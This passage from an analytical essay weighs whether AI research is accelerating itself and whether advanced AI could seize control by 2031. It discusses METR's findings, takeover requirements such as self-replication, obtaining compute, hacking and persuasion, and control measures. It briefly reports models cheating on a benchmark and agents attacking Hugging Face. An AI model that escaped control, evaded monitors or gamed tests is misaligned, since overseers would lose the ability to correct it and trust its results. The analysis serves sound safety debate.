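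### Assistance, automation and runaway growth

People who talk about AI improving AI may mean any of the following:

- *assistance*: human researchers get more done because AI writes code, runs experiments and analyses results for them;
- *automation*: AI systems do the research alone, including the choice of what to work on;
- *runaway growth*: automated research keeps speeding itself up, so that each improvement arrives sooner than the last.

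AI can speed up research without automating it, just as spreadsheets made accountants much faster without replacing them. Even fully automated research might not lead to runaway growth, because progress could slow as the problems got harder. Recursive self-improvement requires automation, though much of the press coverage in November 2026 used the term more loosely.

AI could gradually go from assisting with AI development to automating it. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes a company that hands a large share of its coding and experiments to AI. The next model arrives sooner and does more of the work, so the one after that arrives sooner still. Each round also leaves people less time to check that the new model is safe before it starts helping to build the next.

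### Can a program with fixed weights improve itself?

Sceptics object that a language model can't improve itself because its weights stay fixed while people use it. This is a good objection to the idea of a single program that becomes more intelligent by the minute as it runs.

AI systems could still improve from one model to the next. An agent can write better training code, invent practice problems or find ways to use the same chips more efficiently, and the company can then train a new model with different weights. Similarly, a species evolves even though each animal keeps the genes it was born with. A better scaffold can also help without new training, as Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

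Fixed weights slow self-improvement because every generation needs a new training run, but the delay may be short. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July 2026, another in August or September and a third in September or October. At that rate, a company could produce 30 or more generations in five years, if each built on the one before. Training runs also give people a chance to intervene, since a successor needs many chips and, for now, somebody's permission to use them.

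### How strong must the loop be?

A simple model shows what runaway growth requires. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much research it can do on a given set of chips. Let E be all the research effort so far. Suppose that A grows in proportion to E^r, where r measures how well research pays off, and that AI does all the research, so the effort made each month is proportional to A. Then:

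1. To double A, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before.
3. The AI now works twice as fast, so the doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long.

Each doubling is faster than the last if r is greater than 1, and slower if r is less than 1. The table assumes the first doubling takes 12 months.

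| r | Length of the first four doublings, in months | Level of software after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12, 9.5, 7.6, 6.0 | Infinite, after about 58 months |
| 1.2 | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5 | About 110 times the start |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 32 times |
| 0.7 | 12, 16, 22, 29 | About 10 times |

With an r of 1.5, even an infinite number of doublings would take only about 58 months in total. Real progress can't be infinite, so the formula must fail before then, but it might fail only after enormous progress. The result also depends heavily on the starting assumptions, and an explosion within five years needs both a high r and a short first doubling. With an r of 1.2, the explosion would take about nine years. With an r of 1.5 but a first doubling that took two years instead of one, it would take almost ten.

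Several of the model's assumptions favour an explosion. It assumes that research is fully automated from the start, which is not yet true anywhere, and that r never falls. It also treats A as a measure of useful research, though software that does twice as much work per chip isn't necessarily twice as good at deciding what work to do.

The model's most important assumption is that experiments need no extra computing power. In practice, researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips and time however quickly they come up with the ideas. Suppose labour and experiments matter equally and the number of chips stays fixed. Monthly effort then grows only with the square root of A, and each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the last. With the same r of 1.5, the doublings now take 12, 13.5 and 15.1 months, and after five years the software is about 18 times better rather than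 infinitely better. The loop would speed up only if r were above 2. Buying more chips helps, but then the pace depends partly on factories and power stations, which take time to build even with better software.

Nobody has measured r for AI research well enough to settle the matter, but researchers can now study whether AI has begun to speed up its own development at all.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

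METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed evidence so far. Mother Jones reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks on it, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the dates as 12 August to 29 October. The researchers had access to benchmark scores of unreleased models, figures on computing power and training methods, internal staff surveys and about 15 interviews. METR published its conclusions on 5 November.

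The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores for Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). After weighing this with other evidence, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

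The researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Rodriguez explains that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it but can't explain why it has lasted. METR's best guess is that about 80% of the present acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its research. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would have progressed only about 1.2 times as fast as before without that help.

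Staff told METR's researchers that AI mostly speeds up work that people direct, though there were signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. His statement, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, includes METR's finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

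The 1.9 figure has several weaknesses. METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. It also warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. Anthropic's own estimate of the speed-up was at least 1.5 when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and about 1.7 with Haiku 5.5, a later and smaller model. METR got 1.9 only after adding newer internal models that the public hasn't seen. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could argue for a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change of pace.

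Going faster is also different from continuing to get faster. If a new tool doubles researchers' speed and then stops improving, progress follows a steeper straight line. With runaway growth, the line would keep getting steeper. METR's headline figure compares the average rate before October 2025 with the average rate after, so it can't be used to distinguish these cases, though another year or two of data could make that possible.

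Progress at OpenAI looks less dramatic. The company's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the same index, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Epoch AI estimates that the field has gained 14 points a year since late 2024. The periods overlap and the scores may not be exactly comparable, but OpenAI's rate is only about a sixth higher, far from double. Anthropic may have found something that OpenAI hasn't, or the acceleration may be smaller than METR thinks.

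### What Anthropic removed

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions include most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure and the analysis of what might slow progress. METR saw no serious bottleneck for the next 12 months in algorithms, data, or computing power for training or experiments. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work, and it isn't confident in the conclusion. Much of the redacted evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation.

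McCandlish defended the redactions, saying they protect commercial secrets and avoid giving other companies a guide to going faster. That is a reasonable concern, but it also coincides with the interests of Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. METR takes no payment for its work, but, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes, it depends on AI companies for access and for free use of their models. METR still departed from its host's view, finding that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates the level of acceleration".

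That disagreement has practical consequences, because Anthropic's safety policy calls for tighter protection of its models and closer monitoring of its own research at a threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automated research is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those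 models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including how the company measures up to its policy. Outsiders would find the redacted figures more useful than another summary of them.

### How much faster is each researcher?

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as fast.

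First, a model's overall capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add. Suppose compute and software each used to contribute one unit of growth, for a total of two. To double the total to four while compute still contributes one, software must contribute three, so it has to improve three times as fast as before. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

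Next, better software requires both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, and computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, the rate of discovery rises only with the square root of labour. Making discoveries two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour. Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the required labour keeps rising. Her very uncertain estimate is that it would take about ten times as much labour, as if every researcher did ten days' work each day.

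The calculation is clear and its assumptions are reasonable, but it magnifies any error in the starting figure. If progress has sped up only 1.3-fold, the low end of METR's range, the first two steps give a labour speed-up of about 2.6, compared with 25 if progress has sped up threefold. The calculation also assumes that AI caused the whole acceleration, so it can't be independent evidence for that claim.

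Other estimates of the speed-up differ widely, partly because they measure different things.

| Estimate | What it measures | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2-fold | Pace of Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks | Benchmark scores and hidden evidence | METR |
| 8-fold | Code per engineer per day at Anthropic, spring 2026 | Count of lines | Anthropic |
| More than 2-fold | Researchers' total output at Anthropic | Economic models applied to the 8-fold figure | Kwa |
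| About 10-fold | Speed-up of labour needed to double progress | The calculation above | Cotra |
| About 12-fold | Anthropic staff's own productivity | Informal polls and interviews | The Indian Express |

The count of code lines is the easiest to interpret. Anthropic's own *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity and not quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that researchers' output still more than doubled if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. That condition is doubtful, and others at METR disagree with him.

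The twelvefold figure is much less reliable. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. By its definition, a fourfold speed-up means that AI helps Anthropic as much as if its technical staff did all their work, including meetings and thinking, four times faster. Staff who report a twelvefold gain may be thinking mainly of coding. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same factor. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its sample size and framing. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Today's models are far better, but people may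 still misjudge how much AI speeds them up.

In a more revealing survey, OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their advanced coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. If a team with agents and 60% of its people does as much as the full team would without agents, the agents multiply each person's output by about 1.7. The true figure may be lower, since losing 40% of a team probably reduces its output by less than 40%. The two companies use different models, but it seems unlikely that agents make people 12 times as productive at one and less than twice as productive at the other. The difference in questions probably explains much of the gap, because people have to think about what they would lose when asked what they would give up.

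### What agents achieve alone

None of these estimates measures how well AI does research without people. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's attempt to address that, the *expenditure horizon*. METR compares the total cost, including labour and computing, of achieving the same improvement with an AI and with a person. AI is usually cheaper for small improvements and people for large ones, and the expenditure horizon is the budget at which they cost the same.

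The test case was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have made 82 documented improvements and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that a person needs about 16 hours to make training 1% faster, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then gave AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a recent record.

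The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, GPT-5.5 gained about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5%. The competition's maintainer thought that about 70% of the models' ideas could in principle go into the project, but that most amounted to adjusting settings. The models cheated several times, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish. Their contribution was tiny compared with the estimated $250,000 of effort that people had put into the competition.

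These results are evidence against the claim that AI research was already automated in the first half of 2026, but they are out of date as a guide to the end of the year because METR didn't test Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or any later model. The experiment also started from a record that people had already optimised heavily, where further gains are hard for anyone. And because the AI worked without people, the experiment didn't measure how much AI helps a researcher who uses it well.

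Newer evidence from OpenAI comes from real work, where its agents still fail at more than half of research tasks that would take a person a few hours. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work the agents present as finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. OpenAI staff also think they are better than the models at choosing promising research directions. That ability may be the hardest to train by trial and reward because, as Newsroom America explains, it takes a long time to confirm whether a new direction has succeeded. One OpenAI researcher agreed that he was better at picking ideas but was not at all sure he would stay ahead for long.

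Until AI can make such choices, people will limit the speed of the loop. If AI did 90% of a project's work instantly and people did the other 10% at their usual pace, the project would go only ten times as fast. Automating the last 10% would remove this limit, so a modest improvement in judgement might matter more than a large one in coding.

### Harder problems and bigger bills

Thorstad has argued against an intelligence explosion on the grounds that research gets harder as a field advances. Computer chips are the standard example. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling chip density every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. If AI research is similar, each improvement will take more effort than the last, and a growing number of machine researchers may only keep the pace steady.

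The chip figures support his conclusion less well than they seem to, however. Over those four decades, research effort doubled a little more than four times, while density doubled about 20 times. In the growth model above, this corresponds to an r of nearly 5, far more than is needed for an explosion. Each new doubling took more people, so returns were diminishing, but they were still high. If chips could have designed their own successors with no help from people, factories or experiments, progress would have accelerated. Sceptics therefore have to show that ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, not just that ideas get harder to find.

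Believers, in turn, have to show that r is as high for AI software as it was for chips, and that it will stay high once researchers have used up the easy improvements. Cotra's headline extrapolation, which gives superintelligence within a year, assumes that the acceleration compounds. She calls it naive herself and has called for much more concrete evidence. Still, the November findings contradicted cautious forecasts more than bold ones. According to Zvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

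Cost is another obstacle. The median OpenAI researcher uses $2,400 worth of agents a day, or about $600,000 over a working year at list prices, and the heaviest tenth of users spent around $23,000 a day or more in October. The agents' combined working time had risen from 4 hours a day per researcher to about 46. Measured progress at OpenAI has not grown nearly as much, although the latest work may not yet have reached a finished model.

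An AI company can afford such sums as long as investors expect large returns. It pays less than list price for its own models, and the cost of a given level of ability has been falling. But the chips that run agents could instead run experiments, train the next model or serve paying customers. At October's prices, another elevenfold increase would cost about $6.6 million a year for the median researcher. For the loop to continue at that rate, the agents' work would have to become much cheaper or much more valuable.

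## From greater intelligence to control of the world

Even if AI research does speed up, and machines are better than people at every kind of thinking by 2031, they would not be in charge until they turned that ability into control of the physical and political world. The argument's fifth premise is that they would do this. People who defend it often assume, without justification, that intelligence leads to power and that power leads to rule.

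Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as a broad ability to achieve goals. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor define power as "the ability to modify one's environment". A brilliant prisoner has hardly any power. The virus that causes Covid-19 has no intelligence, but it had power in this sense because it changed daily life in nearly every country. Even so, it didn't rule anyone. Ruling means deciding over a long period what other people may do, and getting one's way when they object. No human ruler has ever managed that alone, so ruling also depends on people who carry out orders.

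### Humans and gorillas

Musk's best-known argument for the fifth premise is a comparison with apes. In an interview with Axios on HBO, he said that when humans "became much smarter than other primates", they pushed the others "into a very small habitat". Gorillas and chimpanzees now live in zoos or in patches of jungle that he compared to big cages, and he called this "one possible outcome for us".

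The comparison depends on the premise that humans dominate gorillas because humans are more intelligent, which is only partly true. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and for nearly all of that time people lived in small bands and posed little threat to apes. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that early humans differed little from us biologically, and that modern people are more powerful because of their knowledge and technology. If intelligence stayed roughly the same while power grew greatly, intelligence alone can't explain the change.

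Accumulated culture explains much of humans' dominance over gorillas. Nobody could make a chainsaw from ore and crude oil without the knowledge of earlier generations. Numbers also matter, since there are eight billion people and only a few hundred thousand gorillas. People also have bodies that repair themselves and run on food, and they had thousands of years to clear the forests.

Someone who accepts Musk's comparison can reasonably reply that gorillas had just as much time but accumulated very little culture, so greater intelligence must have made human culture possible. An AI system could also have culture and large numbers almost at once, because it learns from humanity's writings and its owner can run thousands of copies of it. But it would not have bodies, and on Musk's timetable it would have only about five years. People are also in a much better position than gorillas were, because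 they design AI systems, supply their electricity and can examine their weights.

The comparison with gorillas works better as a warning about side effects. Most of the people who destroyed gorilla habitat wanted timber or farmland and had nothing against gorillas. The survival of mountain gorillas now depends on what governments and park rangers decide. A species can evidently lose control of its future to a more capable one that bears it no ill will, but the example doesn't show how likely this is to happen to humans or how long it would take.

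### What a takeover would require

To take control against human resistance, AI systems would probably have to:

- run and copy themselves without permission;
- obtain money and computing power;
- break into defended computer systems;
- persuade or pay people to help them;
- keep power stations, data centres and chip factories working;
- keep going while governments and companies try to stop them.

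The evidence is strongest for the abilities that need only a computer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simplified versions of *self-replication*, which its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes as an AI copying itself across computing resources without human help. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that success rates on these tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. AISI says models are unlikely to succeed in real conditions at present, partly because they have trouble getting and keeping access to new computers. It found no evidence that a model had tried to replicate spontaneously. The UK government cautioned that the results come from controlled tests and are not a prediction.

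A 60% success rate on separate tasks also doesn't mean a 60% chance of escape. If an escape took five steps in a row, each with a 60% chance of success and no retries, it would succeed about 8% of the time (0.6^5). A real agent could often try again, but each failure would give someone another chance to notice. Stealing the weights ought to be one of the hardest steps, but it isn't necessary with an open model, because the developer publishes them. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that open models are only months behind the best closed ones. According to the AI Security Institute, an escaped copy could do anything from acting as a persistent spam bot to carrying out costly cyberattacks, and even those attacks would fall far short of ruling anyone.

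An escaped system would also need computers to run on. Dividing an OpenAI researcher's daily spending on agents by the hours those agents work gives a list price of very roughly $50 an hour per agent. At that price, running 1,200 agents around the clock, the number that used the message board in the Hugging Face incident, would cost about $1.5 million a day. The true cost is lower, and a system that hijacked computers would pay nothing, but the owners would probably notice that their most expensive chips were busy. Earning the money through crime may also be harder than it sounds. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (September 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the obstacle for most cybercriminals is making money from a break-in, not breaking in.

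AI has become much better at breaking into computer systems. According to the AI Security Institute, models could complete only apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023, but in 2025 they began to complete tasks that typically require more than ten years of experience. To test whole attacks, the institute built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, and estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. The network had no human defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The attack on Hugging Face in July showed that agents can also get into a real company's systems. However, to control a country through its computers, an AI would have to keep its access after the owners discovered the intrusion and started disconnecting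 the machines.

### Persuading people

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor made a testable prediction that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interests. They thought people were already close to the limit of what is possible in persuasion, unlike in chess, where a computer's speed gives it an overwhelming advantage. They also criticised existing tests because participants had too little at stake. In one test, they only had to give up a £20 bonus to charity.

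A June 2026 study counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that donating is not acting against one's own interests, since people often give to charity voluntarily. Their prediction then still holds as worded, but it is now hard to believe that trained people are near the limit of persuasion in general.

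A machine seeking power might need to persuade only a few people with the right passwords, and some of them would help for money. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) cites a more hopeful argument from a podcast interview with LeCun. He expects people to have their own AI assistants, at least as capable as the attacker's system, that block manipulative messages the way a spam filter does. This could work for people who have such an assistant and trust it, but an assistant that decides which arguments its user hears would itself have a lot of power.

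### Who would keep the electricity on?

AI systems depend on people to run the power stations, replace failed chips and repair the cooling systems. New chips are made in some of the most complicated factories in the world, which depend on suppliers in many countries. A machine that got rid of people before robots could do all this work would soon lose its electricity.

Musk's prediction of superhuman work by the end of 2027 covers only digital tasks, which excludes physical work such as an electrician's. The history of self-driving cars suggests that machines acquire physical skills slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor note that AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop. The cars had to learn on real roads, and safety limited how quickly companies could expand each round of testing.

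William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI able to do human research would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, along with explosive industrial growth. They accept that progress would be slower in fields that need slow or expensive experiments. Even if they are right, the decade would begin only when AI could replace human researchers, which it couldn't do at the end of 2026.

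Machines' need for people to do physical work is a strong argument against a machine exterminating people by 2031 and carrying on without them. It is a much weaker argument against a machine ruling people, because a machine that controlled pay, permits and police orders could leave the physical work to them, as human rulers do.

The most detailed study of AI's physical means of attack is about human extinction rather than control of the world. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, written for the American research institute RAND, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon (2025) examined whether AI could kill everyone by nuclear war, engineered disease or deliberate changes to the climate. They thought nuclear war would probably leave survivors even if every warhead exploded. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave about 800,000 alive, so an AI system would have to hunt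 them down. Enough powerful greenhouse gas could make the whole planet uninhabitable, but somebody would have to manufacture enormous quantities of it without being stopped.

RAND's researchers concluded that it would be extremely hard for AI to cause human extinction, but they could not rule it out. An AI system would need to aim for extinction, control key physical systems, be able to deceive people or win their help, and be able to survive without them. An AI that wanted to rule people would not want them extinct and would not need to survive without them. The study is therefore less reassuring about an AI that only needs to threaten people than it is about extinction.

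The International AI Safety Report, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, deals with loss of control more directly. Its February 2026 edition considers cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. It found that current systems lacked the abilities for this but were getting better at relevant ones, such as working autonomously. It also found that experts disagreed widely about how likely such a loss of control was. The attack on Hugging Face five months later showed more initiative than many people expected, but people regained control.

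### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor make the most complete case against the fifth premise. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform society over decades. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, so their argument doesn't depend on progress stopping.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe the feared loss of control in two steps. Greater capability gives AI systems more power, and that power lets them escape human control. People who worry about superintelligence usually assume that nobody can prevent capable systems from becoming powerful, so they try to align the systems' goals with human goals. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can make a model reliably safe in every context, but think people can limit the power it gets.

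One reason is that organisations adopt technology slowly. A new method has to become a product, people have to learn to use it, and companies and laws may then have to change. Factories got little benefit from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines. Adoption is even slower where mistakes can hurt people. A widely used American tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the sepsis.

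The 2026 figures are fairly consistent with this picture. The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census Bureau figures in the Minneapolis Fed's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Widespread use also doesn't mean that AI does much of the work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

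The other reason is that people have many ways to control a system without relying on its good behaviour. They can give it access only to what its task requires, monitor it as it works, and make its actions reversible. They can also install automatic cut-offs, as stock exchanges did after a sudden crash in 2010 in which high-speed trading programs are thought to have played a part. Narayanan and Kapoor add that an AI system would have to prove reliable before people gave it more responsibility. For example, people would never put a robot in charge of a factory if it stole paperclips when told to fetch some as quickly as possible.

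*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) argues that self-improvement would not remove the limits on AI's power, because most of them lie outside the AI system. For example, a model can't repeal a licensing law by rewriting its own code. This is the paper's best answer to people who expect an intelligence explosion, though a sufficiently persuasive or deceptive system might still get around the law.

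The argument has three weak points. First, slow adoption protects people only from AI that can't cause harm until organisations adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor admit in their 2026 essay that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for any organisation to change. Their answer is *resilience*, which means strengthening hospitals, power grids and other likely targets, but they say the US government has been poor at this. If defenders are as slow to change as other institutions, the delay helps the attacker.

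MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly argue that faster technology puts people at a disadvantage unless their decisions speed up with it. If the events of the twentieth century had happened ten times faster, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

Second, they leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and needs a study of its own. That is a fair reason, but an argument about who controls the world needs to consider armies, which may not wait for decades of careful testing if they fear a rival's faster weapons.

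Third, they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, as they acknowledged in their essay of September 2026. They also wrote that they had paid too little attention to accidents during development and testing, and had underestimated how fast AI would improve at particular skills such as hacking. Requiring a robot to prove itself in tests before it runs a factory offers little reassurance if it can escape during those tests.

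They still think the incidents of 2026 support their main view. The agents' misbehaviour became public while they were far from able to do serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done, and the public reacted fiercely. They argue that known methods of control would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, although controlling more capable agents will require new research. This is encouraging, but people hear only about the agents that get caught, so we can't tell from their clumsiness whether more capable agents would also be caught in time.

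### An opponent nobody can predict

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the founder and the president of MIRI, argue that people can't foresee how a superintelligence would defeat them, just as an amateur can't foresee how a strong chess program will beat him. The amateur can predict that he will lose, but if he could predict the program's moves, he would play as well as it does. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore think that a list of required abilities misses the point. On this view, ruling out one route to power proves little, because the machine would find a route that isn't on anyone's list.

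Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* dismisses such fears as part of a myth the technology industry has cultivated about itself. That may help explain why newspapers take the fears seriously, but it doesn't answer the chess argument, whose merit doesn't depend on who makes it.

Greater intelligence can win a contest only when skill can decide the result. The most intelligent player in the world cannot beat a careful opponent at noughts and crosses. Even in chess, a grandmaster who starts without a queen or rooks should usually lose to a decent amateur. A new AI system would start with no army, no legal rights and no electricity of its own, while its opponents would have all of these and AI systems to help them. The system's chances would depend on how much of the contest resembled chess. Breaking into computers does, because there are many possible moves and a faster player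 can examine more of them. Ruling a country for years depends more on chance and on other people's choices, which more computation may do little to predict.

Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the list of threats can't be complete. An officer in 1825 who listed everything that could threaten his fort would have left out aircraft. But aircraft took decades of experiments and needed factories, and a machine that invented a new weapon would also have to build and test it somewhere. Their argument is much stronger for an unlimited future than for the next five years. It is also hard to test, because its defenders can always say that a superintelligence would overcome any limit researchers find in today's systems.

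LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy disagree in a similar way. Koçak and colleagues report LeCun's view that every technological breakthrough brings countermeasures, and that AI advances spread too quickly for one party to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy replies that people can recover from an ordinary security failure but not from extinction. He compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require software to run for a hundred years or more without a single serious fault.

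Yampolskiy makes a good case that nobody can guarantee safety, but a fault doesn't always lead to disaster, as a century of imperfect aircraft and power stations shows. LeCun's history of countermeasures is less helpful if people can't recover from the first serious failure. Koçak and colleagues found that the two men disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure, but not about values or what AI can do today. Evidence could at least narrow both disagreements. Musk seems to think resistance is worth the effort. In the July interview in which he expected humans to lose control, he also proposed that rival AI companies review one another's most advanced models.

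### Losing control without a seizure of power

All of these arguments assume that machines would have to take control from people. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people might give it away. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. A company needs workers and customers, and a state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can all refuse to cooperate. If AI can do their work more cheaply, people lose much of their bargaining power. The process might go roughly like this:

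1. A company replaces staff with AI because its competitors are doing so.
2. Less income goes to workers and more to the owners of AI, and the government comes to depend on those owners for taxes.
3. Officials use AI to draft laws and enforce them, and have less need of the public's cooperation.
4. People who want to reverse this find that their income, their information and the administration all depend on the systems they want to remove.

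People could lose control without any machine seeking power, and each step may look sensible to those who take it. Making every model perfectly obedient wouldn't prevent this, because the models would be doing what their users asked. Some oil-rich states offer a partial precedent. A government that lives on oil revenue depends less on taxing its citizens, and many political scientists think this makes it less responsive to them. But Norway is rich in oil and very democratic, so the outcome also depends on the institutions a country has before the money arrives.

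Narayanan and Kapoor instead predict that more and more human work will consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it, much as factory workers went from making things by hand to running machines. They think companies will keep people in control because badly controlled AI makes too many expensive mistakes. But they also say that when a person has to approve every decision, either the approval becomes a formality or a less careful competitor wins. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar mechanism. Monitoring and audits can avoid this problem only while the people doing them understand what they are looking at.

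Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi are sceptical for another reason. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), they deny that artificial general intelligence offers the prospect of a "truly post-human bureaucracy". If they are right, some people will always have a part in government. But a bureaucracy with only a few people left in it could still be out of everyone else's control.

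### Would that be machine rule?

Machines would rule only if they made the important decisions themselves and people couldn't take those decisions back, even if most people wanted to. Dependence on machines isn't enough. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although its costs are well known. People evidently can't get rid of that technology easily, but human controllers still decide which plane lands first.

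A gradual handover could reach that point. It would begin with consent and become a takeover when people tried to reverse it and failed. If the owners could still overrule the machines, however, the owners would be the rulers. MacAskill and Moorhouse list this kind of human takeover as a separate danger from an AI takeover. The difference might not matter much to a citizen with no say in either case.

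At the present pace, a worldwide handover would take far longer than five years. If the share of US firms using AI kept growing by six percentage points a year, it would reach half in early 2031 and nearly all by about 2039. Adoption often speeds up partway through, so the real dates could be earlier. But most of these firms would still use AI to help employees with tasks such as writing letters, which would not give it control of anything important. In government, constitutions and election laws give the top positions to people, and changing those laws usually takes years.

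AI use varies widely around the average, though. OpenAI's researchers already use agents heavily, while most American firms don't use AI at all. If control passes to machines early anywhere, it will probably be in AI research, where the staff trust the technology most and competition is fiercest. A few companies could hand most of their research over to machines within five years while the rest of the economy changed slowly, and the resulting systems would affect everyone.

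## How far to trust a date

The other five premises could all come true by 2100 and the prediction would still be wrong, because it allows only five years. People have predicted dates for human-level machine intelligence since the 1950s, and enough of those dates have passed to judge the records of both believers and sceptics.

### What makes a forecast checkable

A forecast is easy to check if it gives a date, a probability and an event that outsiders can recognise. "AI will reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, with a probability of 10%" has all three. Musk's July 2026 forecast about the sum of human intelligence has only a date, since nobody can measure that sum and his "may" could mean 5% or 95%.

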